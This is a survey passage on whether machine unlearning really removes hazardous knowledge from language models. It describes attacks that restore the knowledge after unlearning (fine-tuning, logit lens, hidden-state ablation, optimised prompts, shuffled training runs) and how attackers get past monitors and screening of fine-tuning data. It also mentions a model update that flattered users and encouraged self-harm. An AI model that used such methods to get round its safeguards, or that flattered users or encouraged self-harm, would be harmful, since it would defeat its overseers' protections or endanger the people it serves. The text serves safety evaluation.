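The models from SGTM, GRAM and Ghosal and colleagues behave much like ones that never saw the material, both in output tests and under relearning. The two kinds of test give different results for models that learned the material first. The Circuit Breakers model did better than filtering on multiple-choice questions, and the bilingual model's outputs matched those of a model that had never learned Korean, but both quickly regained the material with further training.

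Apart from O'Brien and colleagues' attack, these studies compare models by their outputs and relearning, not their hidden states. Probes would probably find some trace of WMDP's answers even in a filtered language model, as with Gao and colleagues' retrained image networks. Testers could measure that trace in the models O'Brien and colleagues released and use it as the baseline for probes of unlearned models.

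## What a passed output test shows about a safety measure

Few developers have a filtered model to compare with, so they usually have only a score. If an unlearned model gets about 25% on WMDP, concluding that it has lost its hazardous knowledge and is safe to release requires several unstated assumptions. Which of them fails depends on what an adversary can access.

### From a chance score to a release decision

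If adversaries can only prompt the model, relying on a passed output test means assuming that the test questions represent whatever they will type, which is doubtful. In the study by Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts, adversarial prompts drew forgotten facts out of models with near-perfect forget quality, and much smaller changes to a prompt can be enough. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a public Llama model that had unlearned biology with TAR. It scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions in the standard format. When they put the same questions in the model's ordinary chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers find the answer in its written reply, the score rose above 45%.

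*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) traces this weakness in TAR to retain data that accidentally included a lot of forget-set material. TAR's developers cleaned the data and trained a new model, which no longer had the weakness. However, Qi and colleagues found that the new model responded badly to harmless biology questions.

If customers can fine-tune the model through a service, each customer's training produces a new model that nobody has tested. Even harmless training text can bring forgotten knowledge back, so the developer can't assume that the original test result holds for the models people use.

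If adversaries have the weights, the argument depends on the much stronger assumption that any information missing from the model's outputs is also missing from the model. Deeb and Roger's recovery rates of at least 88% for facts from main training are hard to reconcile with that assumption.

At every level of access, a model without the knowledge may still help someone do harm. Bogen and colleagues point out that a user may already have most of what they need and ask only for one innocuous detail. A user can also paste the missing information into the prompt, as with the filtered models, so no test of forgetting can settle whether a model could help someone do harm.

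### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous questions, and jailbreaks get around the refusal. Unlearning is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, so that a jailbreak can't release it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning achieves this. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B: the public RMU model, one they treated with NPO, and one they trained to refuse questions on WMDP's subjects. The refusal training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply to another.

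They then tried to recover the biology knowledge in five ways, all of which require access to the model's weights. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

| Attempt at recovery | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
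| Removing directions from hidden states | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

The first row matters most for a release decision. The model that had only learned to refuse scored lowest of the three, so a developer judging by WMDP accuracy would have considered it the most thoroughly unlearned.

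RMU was less robust than refusal training against four of the five attacks, the exception being the logit lens. NPO was more robust than refusal training against all five, and Łucki and colleagues saw "signs of deep unlearning" in it. Even so, fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which contained none of the hazardous material, raised the NPO model's score to 52.7%, compared with 57.0% for the refusal model and 61.6% for the RMU model. A thousand such examples restored the full score in all three.

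A high score after an attack is good evidence that knowledge survived, but weaker evidence that an adversary could use it. Łucki and colleagues found that the text that best restored the RMU model's multiple-choice score didn't necessarily make the model coherent again. Other text let the model hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

In a later relearning test by Xiao and colleagues, an NPO model's accuracy on biology returned to its original level, while accuracy with their own method stayed close to chance. Filtered models also stayed close to chance under a different attack. So some newer approaches probably offer more than refusal training. Scores from before an attack don't show which ones, because nearly all of these approaches score at chance then.

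### Independent tests of tamper-resistant models

TAR was designed to fix this weakness. It first applies an unlearning method, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that the unlearning survives real ones. Its developers reported that it resisted up to 5,000 updates in tests against 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 fine-tuned the model on the same data with different settings, and that the headline result was an average over all 28. An adversary needs only the most effective attack, so the average can overstate how well TAR resists attack.

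Qi and colleagues reran three of these attacks with the developers' own code, changing it only to shuffle the training data, which had been kept in a fixed order. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed and the third recovered an accuracy of about 45%. Over five shuffled runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the score before unlearning. Repetition matters because an attack that works in one run out of three has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. TAR's developers have since confirmed that the result depends on the order of the data. In their repeats, the defence held consistently for about 500 updates and became erratic after that.

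Training on the retain set alone also restored most of the lost accuracy, so the knowledge was still in the weights. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works by making the first few fine-tuning updates unstable. RepNoise, the other method they tested, failed in much the same way.

Broader tests have pointed in the same direction. For Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, the question was whether models go on refusing harmful requests after tampering. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and discarded any attack that cost a model more than a tenth of its general score. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model's worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. (Some of that gap came from answers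 in the wrong format.)

The results were more mixed against a deliberately weakened attack. One defence, Booster, cut the harmfulness of one model from 0.56 to 0.07 after its settings were tuned to that attack. Defences like this may be worth having against careless or poorly equipped users. However, Hossain and colleagues studied refusal and did not test methods that aim to make a model ignorant.

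Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that TAR and a newer method, SEAM, are vulnerable even without fine-tuning because the harmful knowledge is still in the weights, though TAR held up better than SEAM. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues on similar grounds that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard for open-weight models.

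Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers of defences often find resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that the best methods last for several hundred updates in other people's tests. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 updates, more than O'Brien and colleagues could find in any earlier test. Filtering is a different and more plausible kind of defence, but the figure comes from the people who built the models. After what happened to TAR, it would be sensible to wait for outsiders to test them.

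Qi and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the makers of safes. One common rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover explosives or longer attempts. A developer could make the same kind of claim about a model by naming the attacks it withstood and the resources the attackers had.

### The case that suppression is enough

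Much of this evidence may be irrelevant to a company that keeps its weights private, sells no fine-tuning and monitors how people use its model. Adversaries can attack that model only through prompts, and suppression can hold up well against those, as RMU did in Jang and colleagues' study. The model would fail a relearning test because of a weakness that its users can't exploit.

The company can also respond to failures. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. And the company doesn't have to rely on the model alone. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how developers now combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring, so that one can catch what another misses.

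If suppression lets through one hazardous request in 20 and a monitor misses one in 20, only one in 400 gets past both, provided the two fail independently. They might not, because a prompt that disguises its subject well enough to get past the suppression might fool the monitor as well. The same update reports that sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. That figure appears alongside results on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, so the rate for hazardous questions could be quite different.

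Another objection is that relearning tests are too strict even as tests of removal. In the discussion under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, one reader imagined cutting everything about Harry Potter out of a model so precisely that it left a hole of the same shape. A little training on related text might then restore the knowledge, even though the information had been removed. The post's author replied that an adversary, or a misaligned model, might exploit such a hole too. That seems right for anyone who has the weights. A hole that lets the model relearn faster than a reference model that was never taught the material also contains information about what was removed.

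The stronger argument against relying on suppression is that access to the model can change. A thief may copy the weights, or the company may start selling fine-tuning a year later. Providers screen the data that customers upload, but Hossain and colleagues note that adversaries can craft data that gets past the screening. A company that relies on suppression therefore has to revisit that decision whenever it widens access.

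Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't reverse the decision. Users can switch off any external filter, and the developer can't monitor them or recall the copies. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. The International AI Safety Report put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. Hazardous abilities that first appear in closed models may therefore soon exist in models that anyone can retrain.

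### Privacy and the right to erasure

If a person asks a company to delete their data because they never consented to its use, Bogen and colleagues argue, suppressing the model's outputs may be no remedy. The complaint is that the person's own data still influence the weights, so suppression fails to address it even if no adversary could ever extract anything. For the same reason, it may not matter that the model can still infer things about the person from data that other people agreed to share.

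Tests of behaviour are a poor way to settle whether a person's data has been removed from a model. A relearning test might recover someone's birthplace after their record is removed, because ten other documents mention it. It might also recover nothing from a record that still slightly affects the weights. The best evidence is documentation showing that the developer retrained the model without the data or used an exact method that gives the same guarantee. Someone still has to identify the data to remove. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove one person's pictures should cover family photographs, or street scenes with that person in the background.

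The law doesn't always require deletion. In 2019 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that when Google granted a person's request to remove search results about them, it had to hide the results on its European sites but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Some privacy laws also make exceptions where deletion would take disproportionate effort. Hiding and deleting can even conflict, because a company that filters a person's details out of its model's replies may need to keep a copy of those details to know what to filter.

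Copyright raises a different problem for the never-taught reference. A company accused of copying an artist might retrain its model without the artist's work and find that the new model produces much the same picture. This would not show that the original model didn't copy the artist, because other copies or imitations of the work may remain in the training data. Bogen and colleagues call the inference "tempting but incorrect". If the new model produced a different picture, that would also be weak evidence of copying, since two training runs on identical data can produce quite different outputs.

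They advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts, and to define what those are for each purpose. They warn against expecting a model that can do "everything but X", and they doubt that the technical methods will improve much soon. The results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that this doubt was a little too pessimistic about resistance to relearning, but it still looks correct about guarantees for one person's data in a large finished model.

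### What official bodies and laboratories have said

In May 2024, the interim version of the International AI Safety Report said that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including ones relevant to weapons. Bogen and colleagues quote this passage and object that hazardous subjects have no clear boundaries. Someone could work out formulas for toxic molecules from school chemistry, but removing all of school chemistry would go too far.

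More recent official statements concern safeguards in general. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, a summary of the 2025 document, says that protections against misuse have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks. It adds that outsiders find it hard to verify what companies promise in their safety frameworks. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the full report of February 2026 again found that people can circumvent technical safeguards, and that open-weight models are especially vulnerable.

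Casper and colleagues call tests under tampering necessary for judging the real risks of open-weight models, and say that no standard procedure for them exists yet. Their co-authors include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, but the paper doesn't state an official position. As of March 2026, the team knew of only one frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release: gpt-oss, the subject of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The technical reports for most of the others gave no results from tampering.

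### Claims and the tests that could support them

Each row below pairs a claim with the weakest test that could support it. Most of the claims are narrower than "safe to release".

| Claim | Weakest test that could support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails these hazardous questions | Multiple-choice accuracy at chance, with general knowledge intact | Any other wording or format |
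| Ordinary users will rarely see the material | A random sample of real prompts, with several replies to each | Prompts from someone who is trying |
| Adversaries with only prompts will rarely get it | Attacks by outside testers on the whole service, including its monitoring, with a never-taught model as a baseline for guesses where one exists | Attacks nobody has tried |
| Customers' fine-tuning will not bring it back | Relearning on harmless and related text through the service, with repeated runs | Training data made to evade screening |
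| The released weights withstand a stated attack budget | Fine-tuning and changes to hidden states by outside testers, over many settings, reporting the best run | Any larger budget or different attack |
| The model has lost the facts | Relearning with held-out facts, compared with a never-taught reference after the same training | Skills, and facts that the method hid separately |
| Nobody can tell that a person's data was in the training set | Membership inference, compared with several never-taught references | Stronger inference attacks |
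| A person's data no longer influence the model | A record of retraining, or of an exact method, without the data | Copies that the developer failed to find |
| The model cannot help someone cause harm | No test of forgetting; at the least, trials on realistic tasks with documents and web search allowed | Tasks outside the trials |
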